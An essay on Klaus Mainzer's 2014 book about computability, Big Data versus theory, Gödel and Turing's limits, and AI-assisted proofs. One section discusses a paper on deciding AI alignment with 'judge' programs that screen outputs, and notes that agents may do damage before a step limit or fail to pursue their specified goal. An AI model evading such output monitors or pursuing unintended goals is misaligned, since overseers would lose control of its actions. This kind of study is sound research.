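# Klaus Mainzer's "Die Berechnung der Welt": computability, Big Data and the limits of AI

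## The book and the dispute it joined

*Die Berechnung der Welt* ("The Calculation of the World") is a 2014 book by the German philosopher of science Klaus Mainzer about how far people can calculate the world, and by what means. The subtitle, *Von der Weltformel zu Big Data*, means "From the World Formula to Big Data". A world formula, which English-speaking physicists call a theory of everything, would be one set of equations that explains every physical event. Big Data stands for a newer hope, which Mainzer thinks is mistaken, that enough recorded facts and computing power will make the equations unnecessary.

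Mainzer, born in 1947, studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at the University of Münster. He took his doctorate there in 1973 with a thesis on constructive mathematics, which accepts a mathematical object only when someone can say how to construct it. After professorships in Konstanz and Augsburg, he held the chair of philosophy and philosophy of science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) from 2008 to 2016. The European Academy of Sciences and Arts elected him president in 2020 and, TUM reports, has since given him a second term. According to TUM's profile, *Klaus Mainzer*, the computability of the world has been central to his research since his dissertation, four decades before the book appeared in 2014.

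### Algorithms, correlations, laws and Big Data

An algorithm is a finite list of unambiguous steps for solving a class of problems. Long division, for example, works for any pair of whole numbers with a nonzero divisor, and a pupil can follow the steps without knowing why they work.

Two things correlate when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger report in *The Rise of Big Data* (2013) that officials in New York City compared a database of 900,000 buildings with five years of fire records and found that buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had a lower risk of severe fire. A fire inspector can use this correlation even though nobody supposes that the permit itself reduces the risk.

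A law is a general statement, in physics usually an equation, that covers every case of a certain kind, including cases nobody has observed yet. Mainzer introduces laws as compressed data. The rule "ten times 01" is shorter than the string 01010101010101010101, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the next digit. He finds no pattern in 01100010111001011110, so the shortest description is the string itself and there is no way to predict how it continues. His larger example is counting. The instructions to start with 1 and keep adding 1 contain the whole infinite series of natural numbers.

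A law must do more than compress observations, though, because a dependable correlation does that too. Mainzer also wants a reason why the pattern holds, which a scientist supplies by deriving the pattern from something more basic. Newton, for example, derived Kepler's rules describing the planets' orbits from his own laws of motion and gravitation, and explained the tides from the same few axioms.

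Mainzer uses "Big Data" to mean data sets that are too large for conventional databases and that hundreds or thousands of processors search in parallel for patterns. In *Algorithms are powerful and useful. But by themselves they are blind* (2014), an interview with TUM's research magazine Faszination Forschung, he said that Google was processing 24 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). In data-driven research, researchers look for patterns in such data first and may never explain them. In theory-led research, they start from a hypothesis or a law that determines what they look for.

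### The case for letting the data speak

The boldest case for the data-driven side came from Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the American technology magazine *Wired*. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) writes, "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." He starts from the statistician George Box's saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. Scientists put up with wrong models because they had nothing better, he argues, but Google has an alternative. It ranks web pages by the statistics of the links that lead to them, without analyzing what makes one page better than another. It also translates between languages using only parallel texts, and places advertisements without any assumptions about the advertisements or the pages.

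Anderson begins with advertising and then extends his argument to science. Physicists, he argues, have drifted into speculation because they cannot run the experiments that would refute their grandest models, which require energies that are too high and accelerators that are too expensive. He sees biologists heading the same way, since each discovery about how genes and proteins interact takes them further from a model that would explain the whole. He therefore proposes running statistical algorithms on the data without hypotheses and accepting what they find. "Correlation supersedes causation," he concludes, and science can advance without any mechanistic explanation.

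Anderson's best example is the biologist J. Craig Venter, who began sequencing DNA from the ocean in 2003 and from the air in 2005, and discovered thousands of unknown species. Venter could say almost nothing about what these organisms looked like or how they lived, because he had only sequences that matched nothing in the database. But the example relies on theory more than Anderson suggests, since an unfamiliar DNA sequence is evidence of a new species only if we already assume that species differ in their DNA. The physicist Sean Carroll made a broader objection in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008). He welcomed the giant data sets but called Anderson's conclusion "dramatically unsupported" and held that understanding is in some sense the primary goal of science.

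Five years later, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's *Big Data* (2013) made a more careful case that is harder to answer. It describes three changes in how people use data: they collect more of it, tolerate more errors in it, and often settle for correlations.

The argument for more data begins with the weakness of samples. A pollster who questions several hundred randomly chosen voters can predict how a state will vote, but the same sample is nearly useless for questions about single Asian American women under thirty with a university degree, because it may contain only a couple of them. Having all the data, or nearly all, removes this difficulty. Mayer-Schönberger described another advantage in a German speech that Forum Medienzukunft (2014) published in the year of Mainzer's book. He said that a researcher who has nearly all the data can answer questions that nobody had in mind when the collecting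 began.

Errors matter less at that scale. In the 1990s IBM built a translation program from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in careful English and French versions, but the program stopped improving after early gains. Google used billions of pages of uneven quality from the open internet, and Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger judge that it did better.

The two authors grant that knowing causes is desirable, but they argue that causes are hard to find, that people tend to see them where there are none, and that a decision often can't wait. Canadian researchers recorded 16 vital signs of premature babies at more than 1,000 data points a second and found small changes that correlate with later infections, before doctors could see any symptoms. The delivery company UPS replaces vehicle parts when sensors pick up heat or vibration that has preceded breakdowns. In New York,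 200 inspectors faced 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings. They ordered people out on 13 percent of visits under the old method, and on 70 percent once complaints were ranked by correlations with past fires.

These are good results, and they all concern what to do next. An inspector can choose which house to visit without a theory of house fires. Anderson makes a much stronger claim, that science as a whole can get by without explanations, and nothing in the New York or UPS figures supports it. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger don't say that the figures support it. They call Big Data a tool "meant to inform, rather than explain", and in their book they warn of a "dictatorship of data", in which people stop using their own judgment.

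### Mainzer's plea for theory

Mainzer calls his book a plea for theory and laws and against the promises of Big Data. In 2014 he published an article under the same title in *Forschung & Lehre*, a German magazine for academics. Its subtitle is his shortest statement of the question in dispute: can Big Data results replace theory and proof? He says they cannot, for several reasons.

One is that a searcher has to know what to look for. The proton collisions at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, yield so much data that computers can analyse only a fraction of it. Physicists found the Higgs boson there because Peter Higgs had predicted it from a mathematical model, which they used to work out where in the data to look. Mainzer told Faszination Forschung that without such guidance, a mountain of data would be no help to him.

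He also holds that some truths do not depend on data. Pythagoras' theorem is true because it follows from Euclid's axioms, regardless of how many fields surveyors have measured. Anderson never discusses mathematical proof, so this is less a reply to him than a reminder that the numbers and algorithms of Big Data come from mathematics, which relies on proof rather than data.

People see patterns where there are none, as the old weather sayings show, and Mainzer argues that a correlation remains accidental for us as long as we do not understand the connection beneath it. He acknowledges that a cancer patient will naturally put hope in a statistical link between a poorly understood drug and a longer life, since research into the biochemistry takes years and may come too late. But in the end, Mainzer writes, only the biochemical laws offer a reliable and reproducible therapy. In the interview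 he cites Steve Jobs, who had his tumour cells sequenced repeatedly so that doctors could adjust the treatment, but still died. One death proves little, since nobody can say what a better theory of cancer would have done for Jobs.

Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier use a medical example to argue the opposite. They say that if some combination of aspirin and orange juice sends a deadly disease into remission, the patient should drink it and leave the mechanism for later. Both sides blur the distinction between knowing that a treatment works and knowing how it works. Saying that the drink *sends* the disease into remission already names a cause. A bare correlation would mean only that people who happen to drink it recover more often, perhaps because they were healthier to begin with, and that would be a poor reason to prescribe it. A controlled trial that assigns the drink at random can establish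 the cause long before anyone knows the biochemistry. Mainzer is therefore right that a correlation by itself is not enough, but he asks for too much when he makes biochemical laws the only way to a dependable treatment.

Mainzer still sees value in Big Data. He thinks it would be reckless to dismiss it as American marketing, accepts that it can reveal market trends faster and more reliably than surveys do, and says that the search for a world formula now depends on it. But the claim that it is new irritates him. In his account, the Babylonians were the first Big Data people. They filled countless clay tablets with astronomical observations, harvests and trade, and used the regularities they found to make astonishing predictions about the planets, without being able or wanting to explain them. Greek astronomers, by contrast, built geometrical models to explain why the planets seem to loop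 back on their paths. Later, the English philosopher Francis Bacon told investigators to trust facts and distrust hypotheses, and David Hume went further, tracing the idea of cause itself back to correlations among sense impressions. The Babylonian example also supports the other side of the dispute, because it shows that people can predict well for a very long time with no theory at all.

Mainzer ends his introduction by adapting Immanuel Kant's statement that thoughts without content are empty and intuitions without concepts are blind. He writes that masses of data without theoretical foundations remain blind, that theories without data are empty, and that it takes judgment to bring the two together.

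### From Plato's solids to the future

The book's fourteen chapters trace how the ambition to calculate everything spread from mathematics and physics to society. Chapter 1 begins with Plato, who identified the elements with the five regular solids, and ends with today's physicists, who look for the world formula in more abstract symmetries. Chapter 2 is about Pierre Simon Laplace, the French mathematician and astronomer who, at the end of the eighteenth century, imagined an intelligence that had all the data about the world at one moment and all the equations of motion. He argued that such an intelligence could calculate the past and future completely. Mainzer remarks that a reader today will picture a supercomputer. But Laplace's intelligence needs both the equations and the data, while Anderson proposes to keep only the data.

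Chapters 3 to 5 follow the same ambition in mathematics, where David Hilbert expected a formal proof for every truth, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found limits, and Gerhard Gentzen worked out what stronger methods of proof could still achieve. In chapter 6 Mainzer challenges the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who wanted to replace proofs with computer experiments. Chapter 7 is about quantum computers and the suggestion that nature itself computes. Chapter 8 turns to Henri Poincaré, who discovered chaos in celestial mechanics about a century after Laplace. He found that tiny differences at the start can grow until long-range forecasts are impossible. Mainzer says that none of these setbacks is an absolute limit, and that each led to a more exact theory of what people can prove, compute or forecast.

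From chapter 9 on, Mainzer has fewer laws to draw on. He says that equations predict the firing patterns of nerve cells precisely, but concedes that the link from these patterns to thoughts and feelings is still missing. Chapter 10 covers the internet and the power grids, factories and cities that are merging with it. In chapter 11, on risk and financial markets, he admits that economic models predict badly and that misunderstood models drove people deeper into past crises. He asks whether economics has reached a fundamental limit or has not yet had its Newton.

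Chapter 12, on the social world, is the hardest case for Mainzer's thesis. Nobody knows equations of motion for individual people, so the laws he pleads for are missing, yet he reports that Big Data yields surprisingly accurate predictions from correlations alone. He answers that forecasting trouble in a neighbourhood doesn't explain its causes, such as youth unemployment. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to change the neighbourhood, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. In Chapter 13, Mainzer asks how calculable the future is and insists on the plural, "futures", because people have a say in which one they get. In the last chapter, he returns to the old puzzle of why mathematics fits the world so well.

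### Where AI comes in

The subject in 2014 was data, and the term "artificial intelligence" appears in neither Mainzer's introduction nor the table of contents. He had published a book on AI in 2003, and he comes close to the topic when he describes infrastructure networks that can learn and increasingly make decisions on their own.

His argument bears on AI all the same, because of how engineers now build it. Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger had already described the method in 2013. Engineers feed a computer data until it can infer how likely it is that the traffic light is green, rather than teaching it the rules of driving or translating. Such a system may predict very well even though nobody, including its makers, can explain how it arrives at its answers, which is almost word for word Mainzer's complaint about Big Data.

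Mainzer later made the connection himself in his 2019 book on AI. Its description in TUM's list of his publications says that neural networks (programs loosely modelled on nerve cells) train on Big Data and become "black boxes" whose workings nobody knows exactly. It calls for more explanation of causes and effects, so that courts and doctors can settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. The description of the third German edition, from 2026, has a different emphasis. It says that AI is more than the statistical optimisation of data and is beginning to explain and to decide. If so, Mainzer can no longer assume, as he could in 2014, that computers find the patterns and people supply the theory.

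## What cannot be proved or computed

Mainzer's plea for theory relies on mathematical proof, so the limits of proof matter to his case. Kurt Gödel found one such limit in 1931, and Alan Turing found another in 1936. Some people conclude from these limits that mathematics has to become more like an experimental science, and others that no machine will ever think as people do. Mainzer rejects the first conclusion and does not discuss the second in his introduction.

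### The halting problem

Nobody had built a general-purpose computer in 1936, so Turing described one on paper. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, as long as the job requires, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. A fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol being read. The machine stops when the table has no rule for the combination it has reached. This simple machine can carry out every algorithm anyone has devised, given enough time and tape. Mainzer told Faszination Forschung that it could in principle simulate the supercomputer in Garching, near Munich, and the programs on a smartphone.

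The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm can do this. The usual proof, a later simplification of Turing's, assumes that such an algorithm exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Call the supposed algorithm H. Given the text of a program P and an input, H always finishes and outputs either "stops" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
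2. Use H to build a new program, D. Given the text of P, D runs H to find out what P would do with its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops forever and H was wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops and H was wrong again.

Anyone who had H could easily write D, so H cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so a faster computer or a cleverer programmer won't help. But it rules out only a single method that works for all programs, and it may still be possible to prove what a particular program does.

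Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A short program can check the combinations one by one and stop at the first that satisfies the equation. If it ran for a million years without stopping, we would learn only that any counterexample must be large. We know that it will never stop because Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed a proof that was published in 1995. Mainzer mentions the theorem to show how few steps lead from counting to the deepest problems in mathematics. The theorem also supports his larger thesis, because running the program amounts to collecting data, and no amount of that data could have settled the question.

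### From halting to incompleteness

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check any proof. Gödel proved that such theories cannot settle every mathematical question, although Hilbert had expected them to. Mainzer points out that this follows directly from the undecidability of the halting problem.

Suppose a formal theory proves only true statements and, for every claim of the form "this program stops on this input", proves either the claim or its negation. A computer could then solve the halting problem by generating all possible texts, shortest first, and checking whether each one is a valid proof, until it found a proof that settles the claim. The search would end because such a proof exists by assumption, and the answer would be right because the theory proves only true statements. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, no such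 theory exists.

The unsettled claims all concern programs that run forever. If a program stops, even a modest theory of arithmetic can prove it, because the steps of the run can be written out as a proof. Adding a missing truth as an axiom does not close the gap, because the enlarged theory is still a formal theory and the same argument applies to it. Mainzer says that blind spots remain in every system of axioms. Gödel's own proof was different and, in its later refined form, required only that the theory be consistent. He also proved that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

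### Stronger tools

Mainzer thinks that Gödel's result merely made Hilbert's programme relative, though philosophers have often taken it as the programme's failure. He argues that a stronger theory may prove what a weaker one cannot, and cites Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that arithmetic is consistent.

Gentzen used ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The first ordinal beyond all such towers is ε₀. Any decreasing sequence of ordinals must end after finitely many steps. For instance, the first step down from ω reaches an ordinary number, from which only finitely many steps remain. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in arithmetic. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, into another such proof with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would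 produce an endless decreasing sequence, which is impossible, so arithmetic contains no proof of a contradiction.

Arithmetic alone cannot prove that every descending sequence of ordinals from ε₀ ends, so Gentzen had to bring in this principle, known as induction up to ε₀, from outside. Mainzer compares arithmetic to Baron Münchhausen, who cannot pull himself out of the swamp but could get out with a tool from elsewhere. Someone who seriously doubts arithmetic may not trust this induction either. Gentzen's work gave logicians a lasting way to measure theories by how far up the ordinals each theory's methods reach.

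Turing did something similar for computation in 1939. He imagined a machine with an "oracle" that answers certain questions in a single step, and said only that the oracle "cannot be a machine". With an oracle for the halting problem, such a machine could decide whether any ordinary program stops. But the argument about D also applies to programs that consult the oracle, so the new machine cannot solve its own halting problem. A stronger oracle could solve it, but machines with that oracle would again have a halting problem they cannot solve. Repeating this step gives a hierarchy of degrees of computability.

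Mainzer's view that neither result is an absolute limit is more convincing for proof than for computation. Mathematicians can adopt a stronger axiom if they find it credible, but nobody knows how to build an oracle. As far as anyone knows, the halting problem is still unsolvable for any computer that engineers can make.

### Chaitin's alternative

If every theory leaves out some truths, mathematicians need new axioms, and the Argentine-American mathematician Gregory Chaitin proposes that they find them much as physicists find laws. He measures the information in a theory by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that lists all its theorems. His central example is Ω, the probability that a program will stop if coin tosses determine its bits. The first thousand binary digits of Ω would settle the halting problem for every program up to a thousand bits long. But a theory with N bits of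 information can determine at most N digits of Ω plus a fixed number more, so mathematicians have to add axioms to get further digits.

Chaitin describes the values of these digits as facts that are true for no reason simpler than themselves. He infers that mathematics is "quasi-empirical", a term the philosopher Imre Lakatos also used. On this view, a mathematician may adopt an unproved statement as an axiom if it has survived many tests and leads to useful results. In 2004 Chaitin discussed whether the Riemann hypothesis should be adopted in this way.

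Mainzer objects that on this view it no longer matters whether an axiom is provable or consistent with the rest of the theory. The charge about consistency is unfair, because an axiom that contradicted the others would allow mathematicians to prove anything and would fail Chaitin's own test of usefulness. Mainzer's objection about proof is stronger, because numerical evidence has misled mathematicians before. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any whole number n from 2 onward, at least half of the positive whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This holds up to 906,150,256 but fails at the next number.

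The Riemann hypothesis, Chaitin's candidate axiom, turned out to be provable, however. It states that all the relevant solutions of an equation connected with the prime numbers lie on one line. People had checked more than 12 trillion solutions and found them all there, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). In November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with the company's model Claude. Adopting it as an axiom would have misled nobody, but mathematicians did not need to. Chaitin's theorems show that some truths cannot be proved within a given theory, but they give no reason to suspect that any particular famous conjecture is among them.

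### Can machines think past Gödel?

In the interview, Mainzer mentions that Turing considered whether human thinking reduces to algorithms, but does not answer the question himself. Others have used Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that it does not. The best-known versions of this argument come from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in books from 1989 and 1994.

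Suppose a machine can prove exactly the mathematical statements that people can. Its theorems form a formal theory, and Gödel's method yields a sentence that amounts to "this theory cannot prove this sentence". If the theory is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true. Lucas and Penrose argue that people can see that the sentence is true although the machine cannot prove it, and that therefore no machine matches the human mind.

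The standard reply is that people can see only that the sentence is true *if* the theory is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To know that the sentence is true without the condition, people would have to know that a theory covering all of their own mathematical reasoning is consistent, and nobody does. Excellent logicians have believed contradictory axioms. Gottlob Frege's second volume on the foundations of arithmetic was already at the printer's in 1902 when Bertrand Russell told him of a contradiction in the system. Turing observed in 1950 that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of such limits.

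*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws an ethical conclusion from the halting problem, partly by arguing that artificial agents can't predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. The theorem doesn't show this. It rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program will halt, and people don't have such a method either. Some individual cases can still be settled in advance. A pupil can know before starting that a long division of whole numbers will reach its remainder, and a computer can prove it.

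### What verification can promise

For AI, a more practical question is whether anyone can check in advance what a system will do. Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result to nearly all questions about a program's behaviour. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

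No general test can determine whether a program will ever print a certain forbidden sentence. For any program P, a programmer can write a second program that runs P with its output suppressed and prints the sentence if and only if P stops. Testing the second program would therefore reveal whether P stops, which no general test can determine. Proofs about particular programs remain possible. For example, a one-line program that only prints "hello" clearly never prints the forbidden sentence.

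Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. They assume a "judge function", a program that approves or rejects the system's output for a given input. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. To avoid this, they propose building only systems that always stop.

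A neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and a computer could in principle run the network on each one and have the judge check the output. But engineers also put networks in loops that may never end, as they do with AI agents that act, look at the result and act again. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the loop to end by adding a counter or a utility function, U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R is the reward for reaching state s and C is a cost that grows with time t until it exceeds any reward.

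Melo and colleagues concede that halting makes alignment decidable but does not guarantee it, and that the check may be intractable. A prompt of just 40 characters, at eight bits each, can take about 10⁹⁶ different forms, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Language models already halt, because the software around them stops them after a fixed number of steps, yet nobody can verify them in this way, so halting is not the main obstacle. An agent can also do a great deal of damage before it reaches its step limit. The rising penalty in the utility function will stop only a system that pursues the objective its makers specified, and Melo and colleagues start from the worry that a system may not do so.

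A more workable proposal in the same paper is to run the judge on every output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. The network itself then doesn't need to be verified. But someone has to write the judge, and Melo and colleagues call this the main difficulty.

Mainzer's hope for formal verification depends on a similar condition. He argues that a company can avoid accidents and expensive errors if its engineers prove in advance that the program controlling a production line works correctly. In the interview he gives the example of a BMW factory and credits Gentzen with formalisms for checking algorithms. This is a favourable case, because engineers can specify what a production line should do, but they still have to specify it correctly. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty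 list can be proved correct.

Nobody has a specification for most of what people want from a large neural network. A carmaker wants its cameras to recognise pedestrians, but no engineer can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The properties that engineers can specify are often much less interesting. Melo and colleagues describe a network that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat, and they add a function that keeps this number between 0 and 1. The function guarantees this range for every picture, including those in which the network mistakes a dog for a cat.

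Mainzer connected verification with AI in later books. According to the descriptions in TUM's list, he recommends the theories of computability and proof in his 2018 book to help make machine learning safer, and in his 2019 book he examines tests and verification as a way to certify AI programs. In a book he co-wrote in 2022, he argues for hybrid AI, which combines statistical learning with older, rule-based methods. Hybrid AI would at least give engineers some explicit rules to verify.

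### Proofs that machines found

Mathematicians are better placed than carmakers, because a theorem already states exactly what must be proved. But the labour of writing machine-checkable proofs held them back. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says this work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI has now taken over much of it, along with the search for the proofs themselves.

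On September 8, 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. Formalising the proof and checking it in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof, took another 17 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes the bitter dispute over credit that followed. But the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in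 the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of cubes and pyramids. The conjecture held that the number of edges needed to travel from any corner of a polytope to any other never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and of facets, or flat sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, welcomed the refutation; he had run an open online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts, who had not looked at the proof, wrote that "they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim". She also passed on an AI's estimate that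 the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, far too many for a computer to have found it by examining polytopes one at a time.

A Lean certificate covers the theorem as written, which may not be the one people had in mind. OpenAI's proof allows an outside force, and Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this route to the prize a "controversial loophole". The Hirsch result rules out a fast version of the simplex method, a standard optimization tool, only if the method moves strictly from corner to corner, and Huiberts points out that working software doesn't move that way.

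The Riemann proof shows how much checking a certificate can involve. Eight days before Alpöge announced it, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), describes how the Lean community worked through them:

- Does the file state the right theorem? Alpöge had used a version of the hypothesis from Lean's shared library, which specialists had already examined.
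- Does the code compile? Dozens of people confirmed that it does, although the job takes about 100 gigabytes of memory.
- Has anyone altered a definition or slipped in an extra axiom? Two separate tools found no such change.
- Could Lean itself be at fault? Its core once contained an error, so the community also ran independently written checkers, one of which accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

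Both sides of Mainzer's dispute can find support here. Supporters of data-driven research can point to the scale of the search. OpenAI set many groups of agents to work on different approaches and moved them to Navier–Stokes once a related problem had been solved. Mainzer had contrasted proof with this kind of trial and error using enormous computing power, but the agents have shown that such trial and error can lead to a proof. Supporters of theory can point out that the agents relied on it too, since they could read a stored copy of the internet and were looking for a proof.

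Mainzer can reply that a search that doesn't end in a proof leaves the result uncertain. OpenAI's collection of AI-written papers from October included many that nobody had formalised, and OpenAI warned in its notes that some of these "could have issues", as Fortnow (2026) records in *OpenAI Math Collection*. But Mainzer wants theory to explain as well as certify, and a proof can certify a result without explaining it. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Independent programs confirmed it within about a day, but on November 25 Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that it still lacked a complete human explanation.

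## Whether patterns in data can replace laws

Scientists can't prove a law of nature the way Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, so they have to infer it from observations. A computer can also find patterns in those observations, so Mainzer needs to explain what a law adds to such patterns. His first answer was that a law compresses data, as "ten times 01" compresses a string of twenty digits.

### The shortest description

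Mainzer also said that his other string, 01100010111001011110, has no description shorter than itself, a claim that is much harder to support. The string is the binary form of 405,086, but any twenty binary digits can be written as a decimal number of at most seven digits, so this is only a change of notation. Someone who sees no pattern may also have missed one. The binary digits of π look just as disorderly, yet a short program can print any number of them.

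Mathematicians measure the complexity of a string by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed that much. Large compression is therefore good evidence that a pattern is real.

No algorithm can calculate this complexity for every string. If one could, we could use it in a program that goes through all strings, shortest first, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds some chosen number of bits. The program consists of the algorithm and a few extra lines, so we can choose a number far larger than the program's length. The program would then print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print.

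Anyone can show that data contain a pattern by writing down a shorter description of them. As with the halting problem, the proof rules out only a general method, in this case one for certifying that data contain no further pattern. So a failed search for laws cannot show that no one will ever find economic laws comparable to Newton's.

### Wolfram's experiments

Stephen Wolfram doubted that equations were the right thing to look for. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he proposed studying very simple programs by running them and looking at the results. His favourite programs are cellular automata, grids of cells that change state in steps, each by a fixed rule that looks only at nearby cells. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states,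 and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. This one is Rule 110, because its new states, read as the binary number 01101110, make 110:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1 in a row of 0s, the first six steps look like this (with the outer 0s left out):

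```
start         1
step 1       11
step 2      111
step 3     1101
step 4    11111
step 5   110001
step 6  1110011
```

In the first step, the cell to the left of the 1 is in the middle of 001 and becomes 1. The original 1 is in the middle of 010 and stays 1, and the cell to its right is in the middle of 100 and stays 0. After a few hundred steps, the pattern contains small structures that drift across a regular background and collide.

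For some rules, a later row can be predicted without working out the rows before it. Under Rule 254, a cell becomes 1 if it or either neighbour is 1, so a single 1 grows into a block of 2n + 1 ones after n steps. Wolfram holds that many other rules have no such shortcut, and that the quickest way to learn what they do is to run them. He calls this computational irreducibility and expects to find it throughout nature.

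If he is right, knowing a system's law often won't help anyone forecast it quickly. But irreducibility limits Big Data just as much, because if no calculation is faster than running the system, a statistical search through its past data can't be faster either.

Mainzer presents Wolfram as a forerunner of Big Data who classified the patterns he saw on the screen without explaining why they arose, and who considered proofs too laborious. The comparison is only partly fair, because Wolfram chose the rules himself and so knew the complete cause of every pattern. Someone who searches hospital records or sales figures lacks that knowledge.

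### An equation for every automaton

Mainzer and Leon Chua, an electrical engineer and computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in 2011 with *The Universe as Automaton*. They gave each automaton an equation and proved theorems about its patterns. For Rule 110, such an equation is easy to find. A cell's new state is 1 if the sum of its left neighbour, twice the cell itself and twice its right neighbour is 2, 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise.

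Rule 124 is the mirror image of Rule 110, so every theorem about one holds for the other with left and right exchanged. Swapping 0 and 1 also produces an equivalent rule. Together, these two symmetries leave only 88 of the 256 rules to study separately.

An equation can also reveal a shortcut that is hard to see in the pictures. Under Rule 90, a cell's new state is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Starting from a single 1, this produces Pascal's triangle, with 1 for every odd number and 0 for every even one. The row after 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰) therefore contains exactly two 1s, each 1,048,576 cells from the centre. The equation is a good example of what Mainzer wants from a law, because it predicts the row and explains why it has this pattern.

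Mainzer also writes that the equations give precise explanations and predictions of *all* the patterns, and that he and Chua had found the "world formula" for this small world. Rule 110 shows that this goes too far. In 2004 Matthew Cook, a former research assistant of Wolfram's, published a proof that Rule 110 can carry out any computation. The drifting structures carry the data, and their collisions process it. There is therefore no general method for predicting whether a given pattern will ever appear, because such a method would solve the halting problem. The equation contains the same information as the table of eight cases, and applying it a million times is just another way of running the automaton.

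More processors probably won't help much either. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that if parallel computing could greatly speed up the prediction of Rule 110, it could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer solves efficiently. Most computer scientists doubt that parallel computing can do this.

Wolfram suspected from his experiments in the 1980s that Rule 110 was computationally universal, but it took Cook's proof to establish this. Mainzer is right that proof was still needed after the experiments, even though Cook's result limits what Mainzer's own equations can do.

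### Chaos and local activity

Rule 110 is hard to forecast even for someone who knows the starting row exactly. Chaotic systems such as the weather are hard to forecast because their starting state can't be measured exactly and small errors grow quickly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day and starts at a millionth of the largest possible error. After 20 days it has grown about a millionfold, and the forecast is worthless. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days.

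Mainzer accepts this limit but denies that it puts an end to theory. Forecasters can use the mathematics of chaos to work out how fast errors grow, and so how far ahead it makes sense to forecast. He wants to use it in early warning systems for turbulence and extreme events. Old weather records can't replace this mathematics, because the weather over a large area almost never repeats itself closely. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two days on which the weather across the Northern Hemisphere matched to within measurement error.

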